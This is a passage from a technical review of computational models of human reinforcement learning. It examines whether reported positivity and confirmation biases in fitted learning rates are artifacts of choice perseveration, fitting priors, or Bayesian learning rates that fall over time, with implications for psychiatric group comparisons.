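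These are the Q-learning equations with "I chose it" in place of the reward. The rate τ, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly old choices fade. The traces then enter the softmax rule next to the Q-values:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(Q(A) − Q(B)) − φ(C(A) − C(B))))

The weight φ says how strongly past choices pull on the next one. A positive φ produces repetition, a negative φ produces alternation, and φ = 0 gives back the ordinary softmax. (The 2025 preprint by Vidal-Perez and colleagues prints this rule with two separate exponentials added together. That must be a slip, because it would give two equally attractive options a one-in-three chance each.)

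A model with this choice rule, one learning rate and the choice traces describes someone who learns equally from confirming and disconfirming outcomes but has a habit of repeating choices. Replacing the single learning rate with separate rates for the two kinds of outcome gives the *hybrid model*, which allows for both a learning bias and a habit.

When Vidal-Perez and colleagues fitted the even learner with a habit to the 2017 complete-feedback experiment, τ averaged 0.38 and φ averaged 2.43. With those values, a person who sees no difference in value between A and B has a 72 per cent chance of repeating a first choice of A. The chance rises to 86 per cent after three choices of A in a row and levels off at 92 per cent after a long run. If the person picks B once after that long run, the chance of going back to A is still 64 per cent, because the trace still reflects the earlier choices.

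At τ = 1 the trace depends only on the latest choice, and the same single choice of B would cut the chance of choosing A to 8 per cent. Sugawara and Katahira call this version "impulsive" and the version with τ below 1 "gradual". Palminteri and colleagues included the impulsive version in their 2017 model comparison.

### How the imitation works

Suppose a learner has a learning rate of 0.2 for both wins and losses, β = 5, and a mild habit of repeating choices, with τ = 0.5 and φ = 1. Both options start at 0.5 and the learner chooses A. A win raises A's value by 0.1, which adds 0.5 to the exponent in the softmax rule, and the habit adds another 0.5. The chance of choosing A again is then 73 per cent. After a loss, the two effects cancel and the chance is 50 per cent.

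A model that leaves out the habit and keeps β at 5 can reproduce both figures only with a learning rate of 0.4 for wins and 0 for losses. This makes a learner who learns equally from wins and losses look extremely positivity-biased.

Running more trials helps less than one might hope. This table gives the chance of choosing A a third time after two choices of A, under partial feedback.

| Outcomes of the first two choices | Even learner with a habit | Learner with rates of 0.4 and 0, no habit |
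|---|---|---|
| win, win | 84% | 83% |
| win, loss | 66% | 73% |
| loss, win | 70% | 73% |
| loss, loss | 46% | 50% |

The largest gap is seven percentage points. A real fit would also adjust β and both rates to shrink the gaps further.

With complete feedback the resemblance is closer still, and a little algebra shows why. Call the average of the confirming and disconfirming rates a, and half the difference between them d. The change in the gap between the chosen and the unchosen option's value on one trial is then

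a(PEc − PEu) + d(|PEc| + |PEu|)

The left-hand part is how a learner with a single rate a would update. The right-hand part is never negative, so it acts as a bonus for the chosen option. With rates of 0.3 and 0.1 and both values at 0.5, the bonus is 0.1 × (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.10 for all four combinations of outcomes.

A confirmation bias is therefore equivalent to learning at equal rates plus a bonus for the chosen option. This bonus grows with the size of the surprises and fades at roughly the learning rate, whereas a habit's bonus doesn't depend on surprises and fades at τ. In the 2017 complete-feedback data, the fitted τ of 0.38 was not far from the fitted learning rate of 0.49, so the two bonuses would have faded at similar speeds. An impulsive perseveration term is a poor control because its bonus vanishes after one trial, and the learning rates still have to account for any effect that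 lasts longer.

### Refitting the 2017 data

Sugawara and Katahira first simulated choices from learners with a learning rate of 0.5 for all outcomes and φ = 1.5, then fitted a model with separate learning rates and no habit. The fits showed a clear positivity bias under partial feedback and a clear confirmation bias under complete feedback. The reverse error also occurred. Fitting a model with a habit and a single learning rate produced apparent perseveration in simulated learners who had unequal rates but no habit. The hybrid model recovered the right pattern in both cases.

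They then fitted real choices in three ways, using data from the 2017 experiments and from their own online experiment with 143 people. The next table gives the size of the bias as a t value (for complete feedback, the square root of the interaction's F value). Values above about 2 are significant.

| Data | Feedback | No habit in the model | Habit of repeating the last choice | Gradual habit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
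| 2017, 20 people | partial | 2.4 | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| 2017, 20 people | complete | 11.2 | 7.3 | 2.4 |
| Online, 143 people | partial | 4.7 | 2.3 | −0.5 |
| Online, 143 people | complete | 12.5 | 9.2 | 0.9 |

In the partial-feedback data from 2017, the test for bias gave P = 0.03 when the model had no habit term and P = 0.88 when it had a gradual one. In the online data, the bias disappeared with either kind of feedback (P = 0.59 and 0.36). The online samples were larger, and their partial-feedback estimate was slightly in the opposite direction, so a lack of participants can't explain that null result.

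The complete-feedback data from 2017 are the exception. The interaction that defines a confirmation bias remained significant (P = 0.03), although the two learning rates did not differ significantly for either the chosen or the unchosen symbol. Sugawara and Katahira concluded that choices in both 2017 experiments came mainly from perseveration and that their results did not support the original claim. That conclusion is too strong for the complete-feedback experiment, because the interaction is the more reliable test. A more cautious reading is that perseveration explains most of the apparent bias, and that 20 participants are too few to measure the rest well.

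Model comparison also favoured the habit. In both 2017 experiments, the model with a gradual habit and one learning rate had the best score, ahead of the hybrid. The online data gave the same ranking under complete feedback, but the two models tied under partial feedback. *Active reinforcement learning versus action bias and hysteresis*, a 2024 modelling paper, argues more generally that repetition can be a simpler explanation than confirmation bias. That is less obvious here, because a habit based only on the last choice, which adds one parameter, left significant biases in three of the four data sets, and a gradual habit adds two parameters where unequal learning rates add one.

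Adding a habit to the model does not remove every asymmetry. Sugawara and Katahira applied the same models to the data of Niv and colleagues, whose 16 participants had learned more from bad surprises in a task with sure and risky options. The negativity bias hardly changed (P = 0.008 without a habit, 0.012 with a gradual one), and the fitted φ was close to zero. Some trials in that task were forced choices, which may have kept a habit from forming. The asymmetry could reflect either learning or a dislike of risk, but it can evidently remain in the hybrid model when people are not perseverating.

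### The reply from Palminteri

Palminteri, who had led or co-led the criticised studies, responded in *Choice-confirmation bias and gradual perseveration in human reinforcement learning* (2023). He combined data from four published studies, including the one by his critics, covering nine experiments, 363 people and 126,192 trials. He fitted each experiment with a model that had separate learning rates for confirming and disconfirming outcomes, first without and then with a gradually developing habit of repeating choices. Including the habit significantly reduced the estimated bias, so he conceded his critics' main methodological point. But the bias remained significant in most experiments and in the pooled analysis, and he called it a robust feature of human learning.

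The two sides analysed some of the same choices, so their disagreement comes from the fitting. One difference is that, for complete feedback, Sugawara and Katahira estimated four learning rates, while Palminteri's hybrid model has only two. When Vidal-Perez and colleagues repeated Palminteri's analysis, they found a significant confirmation bias in the online complete-feedback data, even though the four-rate hybrid had shown none in the same 143 people (F = 0.85). The result is fragile because it depends on the number of rates. Four rates fitted to 192 choices are noisy, which makes a real bias easier to miss. Two rates are more stable, but using them means assuming that any bias is equally strong for both symbols.

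In 2024, Hoxha and colleagues described the debate as "ecumenically settled", with evidence for both a learning bias and a habit of repeating choices, and asked whether either one increases reward. Palminteri, one of the paper's three authors, was a party to the debate, so this was not an independent judgment. It also assumed that the hybrid model divides repetition accurately between the two causes.

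### Even learners who look biased

Sugawara and Katahira had made the same assumption, and had written that their hybrid model recovered the true parameters "without estimation bias". Their recovery test gave high correlations between true and recovered values (0.84 to 0.98 under partial feedback and 0.75 to 0.95 under complete feedback). A high correlation does not rule out a constant shift, however, and they had run their simulations on one task with parameters they had picked. Vidal-Perez, Dolan and Moran tested the assumption in a preprint of September 2025, using the tasks and the fitted parameters of all ten published experiments. (They counted the online study as two experiments, one for each kind of feedback.)

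Vidal-Perez and colleagues fitted the even learner with a habit to every participant's choices, and then simulated 1,001 new data sets from the fitted values. The simulated participants had as much of a habit as the real ones seemed to have, but no learning bias. The researchers then fitted the hybrid model to the simulated choices, with the usual priors. The fitted learning rates should have been equal, but they showed a significant positivity or confirmation bias in nine of the ten experiments when bias was measured as the plain difference, and in all ten when it was measured with the normalised index. The estimates of φ were also too low. Part of the habit had been fitted as a difference in learning rates, even though the model included a separate parameter for habit.

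The misattribution went in only one direction. When the simulated learners had a confirmation bias and no habit, the hybrid model did not mistake the bias for perseveration. Errors in the published estimates are therefore more likely to have inflated the learning bias than to have hidden it.

One cause is the prior on φ. Earlier studies, including the one by Sugawara and Katahira, gave φ a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, but gave the learning rates almost flat priors. Under that prior, a φ of 2.43 is about a nineteenth as plausible as a φ of 0. With a couple of hundred choices per person, the fitting procedure can do better by shrinking φ and letting the learning rates account for the remaining repetition, because their priors barely penalize the change.

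Vidal-Perez and colleagues measured the effect by simulating from the hybrid model itself and trying to recover the parameters:

| Fitting method | Error in φ | Error in αc+ − αc− |
|---|---|---|
| With priors | −0.29 | +0.031 |
| Without priors (maximum likelihood) | −0.13 | −0.013 |

In the real data, too, fits with priors gave a lower φ and a larger bias than fits without them. Dropping the priors is the better choice, but maximum likelihood still produced a false bias in learners who had equal learning rates and a habit of repeating choices. This bias was much smaller than with priors but significant on both measures. Maximum likelihood also slightly underestimated the bias of learners who really were biased, so a researcher can't correct the error by subtracting a constant.

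The remaining false bias is a small-sample problem, and Vidal-Perez and colleagues tested how much data it takes to remove it. They simulated unbiased learners with a habit of repeating choices on the 2017 complete-feedback task, using average fitted parameters. They lengthened the experiment from one session of 96 trials to 100 sessions, with 4,000 simulations at each length. The false bias shrank quickly at first but stayed significant until about 7,000 trials, while experiments usually have 200 to 400. At seven seconds a trial, as in Lefebvre and colleagues' scanner task, 7,000 trials would take nearly 14 hours. When the models were fitted with priors, removing the bias took around 100,000 trials.

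The 7,000-trial figure is the point at which the false bias is no longer detectable with 4,000 simulations, and more simulations would have given a higher figure. With only 20 or 30 people, the bias would become undetectable at far fewer trials. More important for published work, the error is not negligible at 200 to 400 trials. Most of it comes from the learning rate for disconfirming outcomes, which the model underestimates and which takes about 9,000 trials to settle. The learning rate for confirming outcomes is close to its true value after about 600 trials.

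In simulations with φ ranging from −7 to 7, positive values produced a strong false confirmation bias, while negative values produced only a weak false bias in the opposite direction. The errors therefore don't cancel in a mixed group. In a simulated population whose average φ was −1, so that people on average avoided repeating themselves, fitting the hybrid model still gave a confirmation bias of 0.04. Individual values in that population ran from −10 to 8, far more extreme than the averages fitted to real groups, so this shows what can happen more than what usually does. Still, showing that a sample didn't perseverate on average isn't enough to rule out the problem.

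### A test that allows for false bias

Since no practical experiment is long enough to remove the error, Vidal-Perez and colleagues propose estimating how large it should be and asking whether the measured bias exceeds it. Their test has five steps, all without priors:

1. Fit each participant's choices with the even learner with a habit.
2. Simulate 1,001 data sets per participant from the fitted values.
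3. Fit the hybrid model to every simulated data set and record the difference between the confirming and disconfirming rates. Any difference is false, because the simulated learners are even.
4. Draw as many of these false differences as the experiment had participants, average them, and repeat this 10,000 times. The result is the range of group averages that even learners would produce.
5. Count the share of the 10,000 averages that are at least as large as the one measured in the real participants. This share is the P value.

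This test compares the measured bias with what a group of learners who repeat choices out of habit, but have no learning bias, would have shown in the same task. The ordinary test compares it with zero. The table compares the new test's results with those of the earlier standard, the hybrid model fitted with priors. "Yes" means a significant bias.

| Experiment | People | Feedback | Plain difference: earlier method | Plain difference: new test | Normalised index: earlier method | Normalised index: new test |
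|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lefebvre, gains only | 50 | partial | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Lefebvre, gains and losses | 35 | partial | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Palminteri 2017 | 20 | partial | no | no | yes | no |
| Palminteri 2017 | 20 | complete | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Chambon, free blocks and mixed blocks | 24 | partial | no | no | yes | yes |
| Chambon, free and forced trials | 24 | complete | yes | yes | yes | no |
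| Chambon, free and forced trials | 30 | partial | no | no | no | no |
| Chambon, pressing or withholding | 20 | partial | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Online study | 143 | partial | no | no | no | no |
| Online study | 143 | complete | yes | no | yes | no |

Five of the ten experiments pass on the plain difference and four on the normalised index. The pooled result passes on both (P < 0.001). If nobody had a learning bias, about one experiment in twenty should pass by chance, and the probability of four or more out of ten passing would be about one in a thousand. The test changes only one row of the plain-difference column, but it reduces the number of significant results on the normalised index from eight to four.

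That row matters, though, because neither part of the online study passes on either measure, and the study is by far the largest data set, with 44 per cent of all the trials. It is also the only one of the four studies without Palminteri among its authors. The online task's time limit could plausibly have pushed people towards habit. An independent laboratory study with untimed choices would help show whether the setting or something else explains the gap. The pooled analysis averages over experiments, so the online study seems to count for 20 per cent of it, less than its share of the trials.

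The evidence for a confirmation bias in the full sense is weaker than the count of five suggests. Only the three experiments with complete feedback can test for it. One passes on both measures, one passes on the plain difference alone, and the online one fails. The two that passed had 44 participants in total.

The test can also change a result in favour of the bias. In Lefebvre and colleagues' second experiment, when the researchers fitted the hybrid model without priors, the plain difference was not significantly above zero, but it was significantly above what simulated learners with equal learning rates would have produced. In Chambon and colleagues' complete-feedback experiment, by contrast, the normalised index differed significantly from zero but not from the simulated learners' values.

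The test is probably strict, because it first estimates each participant's habit by assuming equal learning rates. If a participant's learning rates are in fact unequal, the fit will attribute some of the resulting repetition to habit, as Sugawara and Katahira's simulations showed. The simulated learners then have too strong a habit, which makes the false biases too large, so the real bias must be larger to pass. Vidal-Perez and colleagues confirmed that the test does not find a bias in simulated learners with equal learning rates, but it could still miss a bias that exists. Passing the test is therefore fairly good evidence that habit is not the whole explanation, while failing it is weaker evidence that there is no bias, especially with 20 or 30 people.

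Passing the test also rules out only one rival explanation, a learner with a single, fixed learning rate and a gradually built habit of repeating choices. Other processes could also make people stick to a choice. Vidal-Perez and colleagues list several, including noise in the updating and, under partial feedback, unseen updates, where a person who sees A win might also lower their opinion of B. Vidal-Perez and colleagues suspect that at least some of these would cause similar confusions.

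They also argue in their preprint that the known behavioural signs of a learning bias do not distinguish it from a habit, and they propose a new task to replace them. The 2026 revision, *Learning asymmetry or perseveration? Disentangling overlapping mechanisms in behavioral modeling*, covers the same ten experiments and also concludes that some reported biases are fragile and others hold up across studies. The counts given above come from the 2025 version.

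### Differences between patients and controls

Psychiatric researchers use the same models to compare groups. They have reported unusual learning rates in depression, anxiety, obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) and gambling disorder, and treated them as clues to what goes wrong in these conditions. If a habit of repeating choices can distort the estimated learning rates, two groups that learn in the same way can appear to have different biases when one has a stronger habit.

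Vidal-Perez and colleagues use OCD as their example, because people with a disorder marked by repetitive behaviour might well perseverate more. They have in mind a study by Suzuki, Zhang and colleagues (2023), *Individuals with problem gambling and obsessive-compulsive disorder learn through distinct reinforcement mechanisms*, which compared 29 people with OCD, 17 with pathological gambling and 34 healthy controls in a task where some choices could win a point and others could lose one. In the trials with points to win, both patient groups had a lower learning rate for bad surprises than the controls, and the gamblers also had a higher rate for good surprises. The differences were substantial, with 95 per cent intervals from about 0.1 to 0.3 or 0.4.

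Suzuki and colleagues found no clear difference in perseveration between the groups, but their check was limited. Their perseveration term was a bonus for the previous choice only, the version that removed too little of the bias in Sugawara and Katahira's data. They compared it between groups in the trials where people tried to avoid losses, because a model with perseveration fitted those best. The group differences in learning rates came from the trials with points to win, where the best model had no perseveration term. They also tested a model with both asymmetric learning rates and perseveration, but it was hard to distinguish from the model with perseveration alone. In simulations where the combined model had generated the data, the procedure picked it 47 per cent of the time and the simpler model 37 per cent. They left the combined model out of the main analysis, and report that the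 group differences were the same with it included.

Their regressions, which use no learning model, offer some evidence against the habit explanation. In the trials with points to win, the effect of the previous choice on the next one, separate from its outcome, was 0.43 for controls, 0.37 for people with OCD and 0.24 for gamblers. None of the differences was significant, and looking three trials back did not change this. If the patients had a stronger habit of repeating choices, their figures should have been higher than the controls'. The regressions also fit poorly with the learning-rate explanation, because unequal rates act like a bonus for the option just chosen and should have raised the patients' figures too.

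The brain scans were consistent with the fitted rates. People with OCD, for instance, had a weaker dorsal striatum response to negative prediction errors. This is suggestive, but the prediction errors came from the learning model, so the scans are not a fully independent check.

There is direct evidence that perseveration differs between other groups. *Computational modelling of reinforcement learning and functional neuroimaging of probabilistic reversal* describes two earlier studies in which people with substance use disorders had more "stimulus stickiness", another name for perseveration, than healthy controls. In its own data, people with cocaine use disorder had more stimulus stickiness and lower learning rates from reward than people with gambling disorder. Fitting these groups' choices with a model that leaves out perseveration would probably show a difference in learning bias even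 if none existed.

The findings on depression and anxiety are the most exposed to this problem because the effects are so small. Pike and Robinson's *Reinforcement Learning in Patients With Mood and Anxiety Disorders vs Control Individuals* sets out the theory that people with a higher learning rate for punishment learn more from each bad event and so develop a negative outlook. *Individuals with anxiety and depression use atypical decision strategies* reports that their meta-analysis covered 27 articles and 3,085 participants, 1,242 of them with depression or anxiety. The patients had a higher learning rate for punishment and a lower one for reward. But *Anhedonic Traits Do Not Impair Performance in a 3-Arm Bandit Task* reports that these effects were 0.107 and 0.021 standard deviations, respectively, and the studies varied a good deal.

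If learning rates vary between people with a standard deviation of about 0.3, the larger effect is a difference of about 0.03. The prior on φ alone added that much to the bias in the recovery simulations. If depressed people repeated their choices slightly less than others did, their fitted rate for bad outcomes would come out slightly higher, even with no difference in learning. Nobody has shown that this happened, and the effect could be real. But a difference this small can't be interpreted without a measure of perseveration in both groups.

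Habit is one of several things that could distort such comparisons. *Individuals with anxiety and depression use atypical decision strategies* attributes its patients' slower learning to the strategies they preferred, and suggests that such preferences may also explain some earlier findings about learning rates. In Vidal-Perez and colleagues' simulations, the size of the false bias also depended on how noisy the choices were, so a group that only chose more erratically could appear to have a different learning bias.

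The new test does not solve this problem for clinical studies, because it checks whether one group has a bias, not whether two groups differ. A researcher could extend it by fitting the even learner with a habit to patients and controls separately, simulating both groups, and checking whether the false biases differ by as much as the measured ones. Correlations between bias and symptom severity are harder to correct, because they depend on an accurate estimate of each person's bias. Vidal-Perez and colleagues say that the tools for this still have to be developed.

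## Can unbiased learning that slows down look like a learning bias?

A model with constant learning rates does not fit someone who gives good and bad outcomes equal weight but changes their mind less and less as evidence builds up. In a May 2025 preprint, Godara argued that this mismatch is enough to produce both a positivity bias and a confirmation bias in the fitted rates. The argument starts from a learner who follows Bayes' rule, which does not favor good news or confirmation, so any bias in the rates fitted to such a learner must come from the model.

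### Bayes' rule as a falling learning rate

A Bayesian learner needs a prior, which here is a set of beliefs about an option's win probability before seeing any outcomes. Godara uses the uniform prior, under which every probability from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. If the option then wins s times in t outcomes, the learner's average estimate of its win probability is

Q = (s + 1) / (t + 2)

The uniform prior therefore has the same effect as having already seen one win and one loss. If the next outcome is a win, the estimate becomes (s + 2)/(t + 3), and the two quantities that matter for a learning rate are

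change in estimate = (t + 1 − s) / [(t + 2)(t + 3)]

prediction error = 1 − Q = (t + 1 − s) / (t + 2)

Dividing the change by the prediction error gives a learning rate of 1/(t + 3) after a win. After a loss, the change is −(s + 1)/[(t + 2)(t + 3)] and the prediction error is −(s + 1)/(t + 2), so the learning rate is again 1/(t + 3). Bayesian updating in this task is therefore exactly Q-learning with a single learning rate that starts at 1/3 and falls with every outcome.

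Here is the calculation for an option that wins, wins, loses, wins and loses, starting from an estimate of 0.50.

| Outcome | Learning rate | Prediction error | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| win | 1/3 | +0.50 | 0.67 |
| win | 1/4 | +0.33 | 0.75 |
| loss | 1/5 | −0.75 | 0.60 |
| win | 1/6 | +0.40 | 0.67 |
| loss | 1/7 | −0.67 | 0.57 |

Any other order of three wins and two losses would also give an estimate of 4/7, or 0.57, because the Bayesian estimate depends only on the counts. A learner with a constant rate of 0.2 would end at 0.51 after this sequence and at 0.63 after the same outcomes in reverse. By the 24th outcome, the last one for a pair in the 2017 experiments, the Bayesian rate is 1/26, or about 0.04.

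Under complete feedback, t is the number of trials so far with that pair. Under partial feedback, it must count only the trials on which the learner chose that option. Someone who has chosen A 20 times and B three times has a learning rate of 1/23 for A and 1/6 for B, so the same prediction error moves the estimate for B nearly four times as far as the estimate for A.

### Fitting constant rates to a Bayesian learner

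Godara simulated Bayesian learners under complete feedback. They always chose the option with the higher estimate, which is the best policy when both outcomes are shown regardless of choice, because exploring provides no extra information. When Godara fitted the four-rate model with constant rates to their choices, αc+ was larger than αc−, and αu− was larger than αu+. This is the full pattern of confirmation bias, even though the learners' real rates for all four kinds of surprise were equal to one another on each trial.

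The parameter recovery test that Palminteri and colleagues ran in 2017 could not have shown whether unbiased learning that slows down looks like a bias, because all of their simulated learners had constant learning rates. They recovered the right pattern each time, for learners with and without biases. But parameter recovery shows only that a method works if its model is correct, so it doesn't test whether people's learning rates are in fact constant.

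The table below compares the Bayesian learner with three constant-rate learners to show how the confusion arises. One has a confirmation bias, with a rate of 0.3 for confirming outcomes and 0.1 for disconfirming ones. The other two each have a single rate, one of 0.2 and the other of 1/13, the Bayesian learner's rate after ten outcomes. The first column gives the gap Q(A) − Q(B) after a first trial on which the learner chooses A, A wins and B loses. The second gives the gap after a trial on which A loses and B wins, starting ten trials into the session with Q(A) = 0.67 and Q(B) = 0.42.

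| Learner | Gap after a confirming first trial | Gap after a contrary trial later on |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| Confirmation bias, 0.3 and 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| One constant rate of 0.2 | 0.20 | 0 |
| One constant rate of 1/13 | 0.08 | 0.15 |

The Bayesian learner forms a preference quickly and gives it up slowly. A learner with one constant learning rate can't do both, because it gives up the preference too easily if the rate is high and forms it too slowly if the rate is low. A model with two constant rates comes close by using the high rate for outcomes that build the preference and the low rate for outcomes that fail to overturn it. Because the fitted model has no parameter for time, a difference between early and late outcomes appears in the fit as a difference between confirming and disconfirming ones.

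The two learners do not behave identically. If A loses and B wins on the first trial, the estimated value of A minus that of B is −0.33 for the Bayesian learner but only −0.10 for the biased learner, so the Bayesian should switch to B at once, while the biased learner is slower to switch. But early setbacks like this are rare in any one session, and most of the choices a researcher fits come later.

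### Two ways to switch less often

Godara explains the result by how often learners switch options. Real participants switch less than a learner with one constant learning rate, and both a confirmation bias and a falling learning rate reduce switching, though in different ways.

A confirmation bias widens the gap between the two estimates. In the earlier example of two identical options, they can end up at 0.75 and 0.25 if the learner always picks the same one. Godara analysed this gap with a master equation, a tool from statistical physics that tracks the distribution of Q-values across a whole population instead of simulating learners one at a time. For two equally good options, and with some approximation, the typical gap grows with the normalised index of bias as long as the outcomes are uncertain. A higher inverse temperature strengthens the effect. Bruckner and colleagues describe the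 same widening for unequal options and give the example of a learner who comes to value a 60 per cent option at 70 per cent.

With a falling rate, chance opens the gap and the learner then stops moving. If the same rate applies to both options, the gap G changes like this after each trial:

G(t+1) = (1 − α)G(t) + α(R(A) − R(B))

When both options win with probability p, the difference between the two outcomes is zero on average and doesn't depend on the existing gap. The average of the squared gap, S, therefore follows

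S(t+1) = (1 − α)²S(t) + 2p(1 − p)α²

(Godara writes the equation for half of S.) The first term shrinks the gap towards zero, its true size. The second is noise from the outcomes, which pushes the estimates apart. Early on, α is large and the gap is small, so the noise dominates. Later, both effects fade, but the noise fades faster because it depends on α², while for small α the shrinkage is roughly proportional to α.

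For a Bayesian learner and two options that each win half the time, the typical gap (the square root of S) is 0.24 after one trial, peaks at 0.25 after two, and falls to 0.19 after ten and 0.13 after 24. A learner with a constant rate of 0.2 settles at a larger typical gap of 0.24, but a single trial on which the favoured option loses and the other wins erases any gap smaller than 0.25. The Bayesian learner's gap of 0.13 after 24 trials corresponds to a lead of three or four wins, and each such trial reduces that lead by only one win.

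If both learners always choose the option with the higher estimate, then after 24 trials the Bayesian learner switches on about 9 per cent of trials and the constant-rate learner on about 18 per cent.

This result depends on learners choosing strictly, as Godara's simulated learners do. If they choose by softmax with β = 5 instead, a gap of 0.13 is too small to keep a learner on one option. The Bayesian learner then switches on about 46 per cent of trials, more than the 41 per cent of the learner with a constant rate. A falling rate can therefore look like a bias in someone who follows their estimates closely, but it explains much less about someone who chooses erratically. A confirmation bias is less limited in this way because it widens the gap.

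The learning rate does not have to fall according to Bayes' rule. In another calculation, Godara kept the rate at 0.1 for the first 25 trials and then cut it to 0.01. Switching dropped suddenly and then slowly rose again. The squared gap approaches its settled size over about five trials at a rate of 0.1 and about 50 at 0.01, so the preference that had formed by trial 25 lasted well beyond the length of a typical block. It would eventually have faded. Estimates that follow Bayes' rule eventually converge on the truth, so two equally good options end up with equal estimates.

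### Refitting the 2017 data

Godara also fitted four models to real choices from Palminteri and colleagues' complete-feedback experiment. The Bayesian model has one free parameter, β, because the prior and Bayes' rule determine the learning rates.

| Model | Free parameters | Average negative log-likelihood | Average BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 1 | 9.48 | 22.1 |
| Confirmation | 3 | 6.89 | 23.3 |
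| One constant rate | 2 | 9.12 | 24.6 |
| Full (four rates) | 5 | 6.14 | 28.2 |

Lower is better in both of the last two columns. By BIC, the Bayesian model is the best overall and for most individual participants. On raw fit, which has no penalty for complexity, the two models with biases do clearly better.

The scores are far smaller than those in the original paper, where the Confirmation model averaged 155, apparently because each fit covers only 24 choices. The original analysis fitted one set of parameters to all 192 choices a person made. All four rows match a penalty of ln(24) per parameter. For the Bayesian model, 2 × 9.48 plus one such penalty gives 22.1. Each pair of symbols appeared 24 times in a session, so each fit appears to cover one run with one pair.

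That difference favours the simplest model. On a run of 24 choices, the Confirmation model fits better than the Bayesian one by 5.2 BIC points, but the penalty for its two extra parameters is 6.4, so its BIC is 1.2 points worse overall. Over the whole experiment, the same parameters would apply to eight such runs (four pairs in each of two sessions). If the improvement were the same in every run, it would total about 41 points, against a penalty of only 10.5.

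The real improvement would be smaller, because one set of rates can't fit eight runs as well as eight sets can. In the 2017 scores, the Confirmation model's raw advantage over one constant rate was about 29 points over all 192 choices, whereas multiplying the advantage in Godara's table by eight predicts 36. Even with a similar reduction, the Confirmation model would probably beat the Bayesian one by 20 points or more in an analysis like the original.

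The first two models in Godara's table also differ by only 1.2 BIC points, while the scores have standard deviations of 10 to 13 points. Comparisons within each person are much more precise than those figures suggest, but the averages are reported without such a test. With twenty people, this difference isn't enough to establish which model is better.

Godara cautions that penalising complexity is not straightforward and that the results do not mean that "humans are Bayesian". The results suggest that researchers who allow for falling learning rates will find less confirmation bias than those who do not. Godara adds that hybrid models, with both a bias and a falling rate, may describe people better than models with only one of them, but did not fit a hybrid. The comparison therefore leaves out the model that could show how much of each there is.

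The simulations are stronger evidence than the refit. They show that a learner built to be unbiased can produce unequal fitted learning rates, so unequal rates alone don't establish that learning is biased. They can't show whether real participants learn this way, but one condition in the 2017 data offers some evidence.

### When the odds change halfway

The Bayesian learner in Godara's analysis assumes that the odds never change. This assumption hurts its performance on the reversing pair of the 2017 experiments, where the odds of 83 and 17 per cent swap after 12 trials.

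After 12 trials with complete feedback, the initially better symbol, A, has won about ten times and B about twice, so A leads by about eight wins and the Bayesian gap is about 0.57. B then becomes the better symbol, and A's lead shrinks by an average of two thirds of a win per trial. At that rate, the lead takes 12 more trials to disappear, by which time the session with that pair is over. A learner that always chose the symbol with the higher estimate would pick B on only about one in ten of those 12 trials.

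In the earlier example, the learner with one constant rate recovered in about three trials and the learner with a confirmation bias in about 11. A falling learning rate also predicts slow recovery, so it is again hard to tell apart from a confirmation bias. A falling rate might also explain why the learning rates that Palminteri and colleagues fitted were lower on average in the reversing pair than in the 75/25 pairs. If people's rates had fallen during the first half, a constant-rate model could reproduce their slow recovery only with lower rates.

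However, a strict Bayesian who assumed fixed odds would be a poor match for a person who chose the new better symbol on, say, half of the last 12 trials. Godara describes the model comparison as covering stationary tasks, where the odds stay the same, so it does not seem to test the Bayesian model on this condition.

A Bayesian learner can also expect the odds to change. The Dynamic Belief Model assumes that an option's odds may jump unpredictably at any moment. *Altered Statistical Learning and Decision-Making in Methamphetamine Dependence* applied this model to the choices of recently sober methamphetamine users and healthy controls in a two-armed bandit task. Someone who thinks the odds may just have changed can't rely fully on old outcomes, so their learning rate levels off instead of falling towards zero. After the first few trials, they behave much more like a learner with one constant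 rate. How much false bias a Bayesian learner produces therefore depends on what they believe about the task, and the 2017 instructions gave participants no information about whether the odds were stable.

### Do people's learning rates fall?

The clearest evidence that learning slows down comes from tasks in which people state their estimates directly, because researchers can then measure the learning rate without fitting a model to choices. In *Two time scales of adaptation in human learning rates*, Simoens and colleagues had participants fish for crabs in short blocks of trials on six islands that called for different initial learning rates. Participants lowered their rates rapidly within each block and learned over time what rate to start with on each island. In *Two Determinants of Dynamic Adaptive Learning for Magnitudes and Probabilities*, Foucault and Meyniel (2024) likewise found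 that people update more quickly when their knowledge is more uncertain, as it is in the first few trials with a new symbol.

So people can slow down in the way Godara's argument requires, at least in tasks of this kind. The islands experiment also shows that the starting learning rate varies with experience. People could slow down on a quite different schedule from 1/(t + 3), which fixes both the starting rate and how fast it falls. A fair test of the idea would estimate both from the data.

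The evidence from bandit tasks is less direct. The model that best fitted den Ouden and colleagues' data worked much like one with a falling learning rate. Their task swapped the reward odds halfway through, so people seem to slow their learning even when doing so puts them at a disadvantage.

Harada's *Learning From Success or Failure?* (2020) compared the bias under constant learning rates and under rates that could change. In the study, 113 students each made 100 choices in the Iowa Gambling Task, which has two decks of cards with large gains and larger occasional losses, and two with smaller gains that pay off in the long run. With constant rates, the rate for good surprises exceeded the rate for bad ones by 0.15 on average (P = 0.00001), even though the model included a term for repeating choices. With rates that could change, there was no significant difference (P = 0.94).

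The changing rates in this study do not fall with experience, however. Each one follows the size of recent prediction errors:

α(t+1) = η|PE(t)| + (1 − η)α(t)

Here η is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how strongly the latest prediction error affects the learning rate. A large error raises the rate and a run of small ones lowers it. In a task where prediction errors shrink as people learn, the rate will tend to fall too. But a run of unlucky outcomes late in the session would raise it again, whereas the rate of Godara's Bayesian learner can never rise.

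Harada's equation also makes it hard for a bias to appear. It gives good and bad surprises separate learning rates, but both rates track the size of the same errors, so they end up nearly identical. Each averaged 0.64, and they correlated at 0.97 across participants. A lasting difference could come only from their separate values of η, which did not differ significantly either. The null result is therefore partly built into the model. The tests are also less sensitive than they could be because they treat each person's two rates as if they came from different people.

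Harada's person-by-person comparison favoured the model with constant learning rates for 55 participants and the one with changing rates for 54, so the study can't rule out a positivity bias. It does show that the bias depends heavily on the assumption that rates are constant, though the task, with four decks and unequal gains and losses, was quite unlike a Bernoulli bandit.

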